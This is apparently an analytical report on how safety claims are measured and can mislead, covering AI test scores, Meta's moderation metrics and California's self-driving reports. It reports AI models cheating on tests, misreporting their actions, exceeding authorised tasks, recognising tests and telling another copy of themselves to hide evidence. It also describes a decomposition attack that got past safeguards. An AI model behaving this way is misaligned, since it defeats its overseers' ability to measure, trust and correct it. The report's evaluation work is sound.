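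### Reasons to doubt the estimate

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, and to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. These points come from METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries in German.

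The slow start could considerably exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year in the earlier period but would have gained 13 under normal conditions, a present rate of 19 is 1.9 times the earlier rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one. The focus on checkable tasks also raises a question of construct validity, because a model can improve quickly at problems with a right answer but slowly at choosing which problem to study.

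Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can raise scores rapidly even if people do all the research. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because developers introduced them before October 2025 and the earlier period already includes part of their effect.

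METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' growing real-world effect.

### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who compared the report with Anthropic's policy, wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". METR's central estimates are so close to the threshold that whether it has been crossed may depend on how strictly one attributes the doubling to AI.

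If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times its former level. For AI alone to double the pace, the total pace would have to be 2.25 times its former level, which is well within METR's range but above its central estimate. The central estimate does meet a looser reading of the threshold, in which the total pace must double and AI must be the main reason. These calculations add the effects of the separate causes together, which may be wrong because better models also help researchers make better use of computing power.

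Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish did not dispute the findings. He wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold.

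According to KSL, METR concluded in its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The automation index could not have revealed this, because it describes who does the work and has no baseline for how quickly the work leads to better models. METR could compare Anthropic's public account with the internal data and add models that no outsider had seen.

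### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check little of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, as some did. A table in the public version shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

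The benchmark comparison is the only part of its case that METR was allowed to make in public. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR says it is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

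McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to withhold training methods, and perhaps also an analysis of bottlenecks, which could show a rival where to invest. According to KSL, METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the size of the speed-up. McCandlish's argument is less convincing for those estimates, because a rival would learn much less from a more precise figure than from an explanation of how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

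## Safety test scores and capability thresholds

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research, but it publishes a lot about its safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and gives definitions and margins of error for many of its scores. But even a carefully reported score is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would have scored about as well.

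### How a refusal score is made

Anthropic calculates one common type of score by giving a model single prompts that ask for something harmful, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. A grader decides whether each answer helped with the harm, and the *harmless response rate* is the share of answers that did not. Anthropic reports this rate for the bare model, which programmers use through the API, and for the model on the chat site claude.ai, where it also receives standing instructions that include safety rules. Both rates exclude the effect of the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in real use.

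A safety score depends on how strictly the answers are graded. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly to see more kinds of failure, and it marked many such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same answers a higher score.

An overall score can hide a large change in one policy area. If all 16 areas had equal weight, a fall of 27 percentage points in one would lower the overall score by only 1.7 points.

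A model could also get 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic reports how often each model refuses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of these prompts on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, which means excessive caution does not explain its scores.

### Scores for successive Claude models

The table combines results from the September card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

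| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% in July, 99.54% in September |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Some of the differences between the API scores are real, although the scores look similar. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the prompts and its predecessor, Fable 5, to 3.1%. That gap is well outside the margins of error, so Anthropic published a score that had got worse. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The overall score is therefore little evidence of whether Fable 5.1 is more likely to help with, say, a biological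 weapon.

Small differences in score may mean nothing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score 0.15 points apart, even though they appear to be the same model with different safeguards, and this test leaves those safeguards out.

The ranking also depends on where Anthropic runs the test. Fable 5.1 has the lowest score on the API but nearly matches the highest on claude.ai. Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose by 1.03 points between the two cards, slightly more than the range of claude.ai scores in the September card. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to routine updates of its tests, but Fable 5's API score stayed the same, so a change in the standing instructions might also be responsible.

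Comparing scores over longer periods is even harder because the test has changed. In 2025, Anthropic reported 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, both higher than Opus 5's score this July. *Section 8* of hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card lists three changes to the test's categories, including a new category for illegal drugs, where later models lost many of their points. The older models may have scored higher partly because they faced fewer questions about illegal drugs.

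High scores on single prompts can make a safety problem look nearly solved when models still often fail in longer conversations. Anthropic also has an AI model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful, and measures how often the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In July, the five models being compared gave harmless answers to 98.8–99.7% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm on the API, but handled only 54–69% of the conversations appropriately. Mythos 5 had the best score on the single prompts and the worst on the conversations, though the margins of error for the conversations are 9 to 14 points, too wide to rank the models with confidence.

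### How a good score loses its meaning

On single prompts about child safety, four of the five models in the July card scored 100% on the API and the fifth scored 99.95%. Anthropic calls this test saturated, meaning that the scores are too high to distinguish between models. A saturated test can still serve as an alarm, since a score of 90% for the next model would be a clear sign of trouble.

Saturation is common in AI testing generally. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Anthropic does better by publishing margins of error, but these don't account for the choice of prompts or mistakes by the grader.

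Training can raise a model's safety score without making the model equally safe outside the test. If the examples used to train it to refuse harmful requests closely resemble the test, the model may learn to refuse familiar wordings and still answer the same requests in a new form. Readers usually can't check whether this has happened. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the 2025 transparency index, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped.

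A test may also miss the same cases as the safeguard it assesses. To measure how well Fable 5.1's filters block risky searches for software flaws, Anthropic used its monitoring probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to sample user traffic, which an AI model then graded. If the filters rely on similar signals, they may miss the same requests as the probes, and those requests never enter the test. Suppose that users make 1,000 harmful requests. The probes pick out 700, of which the filters block 690, but the filters block only 60 of the 300 that the probes miss. The measured block rate would be 98.6%, while the true rate would be 75%.

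AI graders also make mistakes. Yu and colleagues built a small test of how AI models respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, and compared their AI grader's ratings with an expert's on 30 answers. The ratings matched exactly on 77% of the answers. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning that the answer did not state outright. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models' dishonest answers fooled every monitor that judged only the output.

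Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, so the ordinary test had made the model look somewhat better than it was. However, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the effect was still small. A more capable model might recognise tests more reliably, and researchers can correct for this only if their method of suppressing that recognition works.

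### What reviews of safety tests have found

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The rest used their creators' own definitions of terms such as "toxic" or "harmful", so two tests with the same name may measure different things. Of all 210, 81% covered only known risks, 79% mainly reported the share of cases passed or failed, and 68% used single prompts rather than conversations. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

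A pass rate alone does not tell readers how often people will encounter a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, these subjects made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The estimated rates of failure in real use are therefore

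self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 91,000 requests

sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 1 in 111 requests

In the test, the model failed about seven times as often on sexual content, but users would encounter those failures about 800 times as often. (Yu and colleagues report a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from their formula.) The calculation leaves out severity, and one harmful answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of unwanted sexual ones. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

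Scores for resistance to attack are particularly hard to compare. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get round a model's safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chouldechova and others, which found that comparisons of these rates across systems often rest on mismatched or poor measurements, and that how researchers measured success often mattered more than the quality of the attacks. For example, if an attack has a 5% chance of working on each attempt and the tester may try each prompt 20 times, it will work at least once on about 64% of prompts (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming independent attempts. Two developers with equally robust models could therefore report 5% and 64% because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

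Test results also depend on whether success means getting a complete attack from the tested model alone or ending up with a working attack by any means. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model to complete the attack. Anthropic's policy allows the individual requests, and the company expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided.

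In 2024, Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present general gains in ability as progress on safety. For example, a test of truthfulness may reward a model for knowing more facts, so the score can rise even if nobody has worked on honesty. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) describe the 2024 study as an audit of the gap between safety claims and the evidence for them, and they report a similar audit of academic papers on what AI can do. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested.

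Since 2024, researchers have documented the weaknesses of AI tests more thoroughly, and some have proposed remedies. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require authors to list each safety claim with the evidence needed to check it. Authors could not use a claim to argue that a model is safe enough to release if nobody outside could examine the evidence, even in confidence. The rule would apply to conference papers but not to system cards.

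Anthropic's recent refusal scores don't fit the safetywashing pattern. They fell on the API while its models became more capable, so Anthropic could hardly use them to present greater capability as greater safety. The scores still have the other problems described above.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

An independent tester can also get very different results from the same model, depending on the definition of success. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

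| How METR scores an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, which does not count cheating as success. If cheating is counted as success, the model could handle tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

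Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Ignoring them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it did not do, although its skill at finding loopholes is also relevant to safety. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

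Suppose a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold by one rule and above it by the other two, and the developer could choose the rule after seeing the results. METR avoided relying on the measured time horizon. It judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

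### From scores to thresholds

Decisions about capability thresholds usually involve this kind of judgement, because no single test measures the abilities that the thresholds describe. For example, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model could replace one of the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's automated tests cover narrower skills, such as designing RNA sequences. Opus 5 did about as well on these tests as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. It had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, so it concluded that Opus 5 was too.

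Comparing a new model with an older one is sensible, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Anthropic took the same approach to its other thresholds, and complains that its autonomy tests are fully saturated, so the company is "going on vibes". Once a model completes every task in a capability test, its developer can no longer use the test to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

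Anthropic tests whether its models can run influence campaigns on their own. In July, it reported that a version of Opus 5 without safety training was well below the ability needed to do this. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 (the less restricted form of Fable 5.1), also without safety training, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

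Both conclusions are reasonable on their own. A model that cannot manipulate simulated people would probably struggle with real ones, and success in a simulation may not carry over to real people. But if Anthropic treats low scores as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive, the test can never show that a model has reached the threshold. An auditor should therefore ask what further evidence would settle the question, and what precautions the company takes until it has that evidence.

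### When OpenAI's tests had consequences

OpenAI took precautions over GPT-6 Astra before it had determined whether the model had reached a capability threshold. Under its policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

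After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra* (2026)). OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

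The rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). The rating may have had some commercial value, because it showed customers and investors that OpenAI had an unusually capable model. It is therefore weaker evidence of candour than an admission that a model behaved badly.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Abandoning a launch is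 expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's tests can lead to a result the company does not want.

These tests were more informative than a saturated refusal score. A working attack on a well-defended system is hard to produce by accident, and a model that recognises a test cannot use that knowledge to fake one, so the evidence that Astra could carry out such attacks is strong. A failure to find any would have been much weaker evidence that it could not, because a model can make itself look less dangerous by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI had also set the criteria for a Critical rating in advance, though its leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards.

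The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra examined what the model did as well as what it said. Testers must compare a model's account of its actions with a separate record of them to find out that it has misreported them. A model trained to give acceptable answers can still fail this comparison. The tests also distinguished between successive models.

OpenAI also measured persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that did almost nothing would easily pass a test of permissions alone, because it would stay within them. Measuring persistence too helps identify such a model, much as measuring the refusal rate for harmless prompts helps identify one that refuses everything.

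Outsiders can check little about the decision because neither Rai nor Mint gives a score or a pass mark. Readers cannot tell how far the model fell short or how close earlier models came to failing. OpenAI was also under scrutiny over security incidents involving its experimental systems, which may have made it more cautious than the test results alone would have. If OpenAI published results from the same tests for the models it has released, readers could see whether it applies the same standard when it is under less scrutiny.

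A future model that passes these tests may have learned to evade detection. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. METR might therefore become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR considers it impossible to determine with ordinary pre-release tests whether a model is hiding faults, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

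## Company-defined figures in social media and self-driving car reports

Outsiders rarely learn how a company's published safety figures compare with its private estimates. Facebook (now Meta) is an exception, because it has published regular figures on harmful content since 2018, and in 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents containing estimates of the same problem. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have reported to the state for even longer, under a rule that defined what to count but left a lot to their interpretation. In both cases, regulators later tried to improve the reporting.

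### Meta's proactive rate

Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the proactive rate as the number of pieces of content that Meta found and acted on before users reported them, divided by the total number it acted on. Acting can mean removing a post or covering it with a warning. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the rate for hate speech was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017, meaning users had reported most of the hate speech the company removed. By October 2021, the rate was over 97%.

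Harmful posts that the company never acted on are missing from the denominator. Suppose that users publish 1,000,000 hateful posts in a month. Software finds and removes 29,100 of them, and staff remove another 900 after users complain. The proactive rate is

29,100 / (29,100 + 900) = 97%

even though 970,000 hateful posts stay up. If the software had removed 873,000 posts and staff another 27,000, the rate would also have been 97%, but only 100,000 posts would have stayed up.

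The rate can rise because a company pays less attention to complaints. Suppose the software removes 20,000 posts both this year and last year, but removals after complaints fall from 20,000 to 600 because staff have less time for them. The proactive rate rises from 50% to 97%, while total removals fall by almost half. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints around 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This inflated the apparent success of its AI in the public figures. It is unclear how much of the rise to 97% came from these changes, because Facebook also improved its software.

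The proactive rate is not guaranteed to be high. At the end of 2021, it was 58.8% for bullying on Facebook. It helps show whether users have to do most of the reporting themselves, but it is poor evidence of how much harmful content Meta misses. Meta has encouraged readers to use it for that anyway. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) states that the rate "typically reflects how effective AI is in a particular policy area". In its current definition, Meta still calls the rate an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, but adds that the rate leaves out the violations it failed to detect.

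Some readers mistook the figure for the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. Fox Business's *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI was removing more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous.

### The internal estimates and Meta's reply

Facebook's employees had much lower estimates of what the software removed. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that the posts the software deleted accounted for only 2% of hate-speech views on Facebook. He thought getting beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term would be very difficult without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement. Fox Business describes the 0.6% as a share of all violating content, while an article reposted by the AI Incident Database describes it as a share of views.

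The public 97% and the internal 3–5% can both be correct, because the first is a share of the content Facebook acted on and the second is a share of the views of all hate speech. The internal figure may understate how well the software worked. If employees counted only actual views, a post that the software removed within seconds would add almost nothing to the total, however many people might have seen it otherwise. The estimates also leave out posts that staff removed after complaints. Facebook may therefore have dealt with considerably more than 5% of hateful posts, but nothing in the estimates suggests a share near 97%.

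Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, denied that the company had deliberately misrepresented its progress. Rosen (2021) argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that removal is only one of its tools. Facebook deletes a post automatically only if it is confident that it is hate speech, because a lower threshold would hurt people who describe or condemn hatred. When less sure, it may show the post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. These are good reasons for a low rate of automatic removal. But Rosen offered no estimate of his own for the share of hate speech that Facebook removed, and he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He asked readers to judge the company by prevalence instead.

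### Prevalence

Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that were views of violating content. Meta samples views and has at least two people check whether each piece of content broke Meta's rules, with a third settling disagreements. In October 2021, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. Posts that the software missed can appear in the sample, so prevalence includes failures that the proactive rate leaves out. In a May 2022 press call, Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity had risen from 0.03% to 0.04% because of spammers (Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022)).

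The table gives both measures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

| Policy area | Prevalence | Pieces of content acted on | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% |
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.03–0.04% | 12.4 million | 96.6% |
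| Child sexual exploitation | not published | 19.8 million | 99.0% |

In the last row, readers had a proactive rate of 99% but no estimate of how much of this material people still saw.

One weakness of prevalence is that a tiny percentage of Facebook's views is still a very large number. When the company first published the figure in November 2020, it was 10 to 11 views in 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, replied that daily users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year, according to *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020). This estimate implies about 480 trillion total views a year, or more than 700 a day for each of the roughly 1.8 billion people who used Facebook daily, which seems high but not absurd.

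An average can also hide a concentrated problem. If prevalence is 0.01% in 99% of views and 4% in the remaining 1%, perhaps in one language or one network of groups, the overall figure is 0.05%.

Outside experts had pointed out some of these gaps two years before the leak. In 2018, Facebook set up an advisory group of specialists in statistics, criminology and governance to assess its metrics. According to Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to how authorities measure crime. But it recommended that Facebook also report the content it acted on as a share of all estimated violating content, which would have been close to a catch rate.

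Facebook replied that this would need "an entirely new and separate labeling and measurement effort", and did not make it a priority. *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (Plumb, 2019) gives the technical reasons. Posts that few people see rarely appear in a sample of views, and Facebook would have had to sample posts continuously to include those that its software removed quickly. These problems make a precise figure hard to produce, but by March 2021 Facebook's employees had produced similar rough estimates, based on views, for internal use.

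Prevalence also depends on the rules that define a violation. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and began relying more on user reports for less severe violations (Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025)). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta then acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in a quarter, the fewest since 2018 and about 80% fewer than at the end of 2021. Meta reported that prevalence had barely changed for most kinds of violation. The stable prevalence may mean that many of the earlier removals had achieved little. But for hateful content, it does not show that users saw the same amount as before, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations.

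### What EY examined

In May 2022, Meta published an assessment of its figures by the accounting firm EY. On the press call, Rosen said that the advisory group had dealt with whether Meta was asking the right questions, and EY with whether it was getting the answers right, because "no company should be grading their own homework".

EY examined two assertions by Meta's management. One was that the company had effective internal controls over its reporting process at the end of 2021, judged against the framework Meta uses for its financial reporting. The other was that it had calculated the figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria. EY's staff inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the people responsible. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY had access to dozens of employees. EY concluded that both assertions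 were fairly stated in all material respects.

This is useful evidence that Meta did not invent its figures or make large arithmetical errors. But Meta wrote the criteria, and EY expressed no opinion on the company's rules or on how it identified, labelled and acted on violating content. Labelling errors affect even the prevalence estimate, which is calculated from reviewers' labels. If reviewers look at 100,000 views, label 25 as hate speech and miss another 25, the true prevalence is 0.05%, but an accountant who recalculates it from the labels will get 0.025%. EY also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results.

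Later changes to the proactive rate illustrate the warning. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a log of changes to the company's metrics, lists two in 2023. In February, Meta stopped counting content as proactively found if a user had reported it before Meta acted, even if Meta's software had detected it first. This made the definition stricter but had little effect on the figures. In November, Meta stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the rate rose for several kinds of violation. The second change seems reasonable, since someone who reports a post may never have read the comments. But detection had not improved, and an accountant could have approved the figures under either definition. Meta did disclose both changes, and for the first it published results from both the old and new methods.

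### The European Union's templates and audits

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content, and puts extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. At first, platforms decided for themselves how to present the data. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, analysed the 2024 reports of seven very large platforms and concluded that they fell short of real accountability for the moderation of illegal content.

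Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect data to fit a common template. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out categories of content, reporting periods and instructions for each figure. Platforms must keep every version of a report public for at least five years and clearly mark corrected versions, which makes it harder to replace an awkward figure without anyone noticing. The first reports in this format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

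The template still allows for differences. Platforms use it to report how many measures they took on their own initiative, and a reader could use that number to calculate something like the proactive rate, with the same gap in the denominator. But the Commission counts a measure as the platform's own initiative unless it followed a government order or a notice under the act's procedure for reporting illegal content. If Meta removed a post after an ordinary complaint about its house rules, the removal would lower Meta's proactive rate but might count as own initiative in the European report.

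When platforms calculate the median time to take action, they may also leave out notices they decided not to act on. Suppose a platform acts on 100 notices after two hours each and rejects 900 after three weeks each. It can report a median of two hours, although most people waited three weeks for a decision.

More promisingly, the template asks for the precision and recall of automated tools, according to the blogger Kieran Maynard. Precision is the share of flagged content that breaks the rules, and recall is the catch rate, which Meta's proactive rate did not measure. The recall that a platform reports depends on how it finds the content its tools missed. Suppose there are 1,000 illegal posts, and the tools find 50 while users report another 50. A platform that looks only at those 100 will calculate a recall of 50%, but one that checks a random sample of all posts should arrive at about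 5%. Maynard adds that platforms still define the categories differently, so even accurate recall figures may not be comparable.

The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their obligations under the act, including the duty to publish reports. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Because the overall opinion may be negative for reasons unrelated to the metrics, a reader interested in them has to look up the conclusions on reporting.

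KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, published in January 2026, compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. Those audits could not have covered the new figures, because the first harmonised reports were not due until the following month. The reporting duty is part of the audit, so Maynard's claim that no outside auditor verifies the numbers at all is too strong. But an auditor can conclude that a platform published the required figures by a documented method without establishing that its recall figure captures what the tools missed.

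Researchers have checked some claims without waiting for auditors, because the act also requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale* describes how researchers found that X claimed in these statements to rely only on manual moderation, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) recommends more such cross-checking between the reports that the act requires. Cross-checking can reveal contradictions, but it will miss a mistake that a platform repeats in both places.

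### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced its reporting rule in 2014, when companies were testing self-driving cars with a person ready to take over. Each company with a testing permit had to report every year how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how many *disengagements* had occurred. A disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology has failed or the driver must take control immediately for safety. Companies also had to describe the circumstances of each one, including the type of road.

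The second half of the definition requires judgement. A driver who takes over near a school may have prevented an accident or may just have been cautious. In its first report, Google wrote that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It counted 341 of these as disengagements over about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. In 272 cases the system had detected a failure, and in 69 the driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed the driver takeovers in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, or one every 32,600 miles. A reader could therefore judge the same cars very differently from the total exits from self-driving mode, the reported disengagements or the simulated collisions.

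Apple changed which disengagements it counted in the middle of a reporting year. Its report for 2018 listed about 69,500 disengagements over some 80,000 miles, or nearly one per mile. But from July of that year, Apple counted only what it called important disengagements, and it recorded 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Its cars may have improved, but it is hard to believe that improvement alone explains such a large drop within a few months.

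Journalists nevertheless used the reports to rank companies. For 2019, the leaders were:

| Company | Miles in self-driving mode | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo (formerly Google's project) | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu's lead was not statistically significant. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% interval for the true rate, given six disengagements in 108,300 miles, runs from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, which includes both competitors' rates.

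The choice of roads can have a larger effect. Suppose a car disengages once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its testing on motorways will average about 6,900 miles per disengagement. If it does 90% in cities, the same car will average about 1,100. Companies could also test difficult situations in another state, where California's rule did not apply.

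The disengagement reports exclude some driving and some human help. Tesla has reported few or no self-driving miles in most years, because it classifies the system in its customers' cars as driver assistance. The reports also exclude miles driven under a commercial deployment permit. Advice from a remote employee doesn't count as a disengagement if the car stays in self-driving mode. In 2023, Cruise acknowledged that its robotaxis needed remote assistance every few miles.

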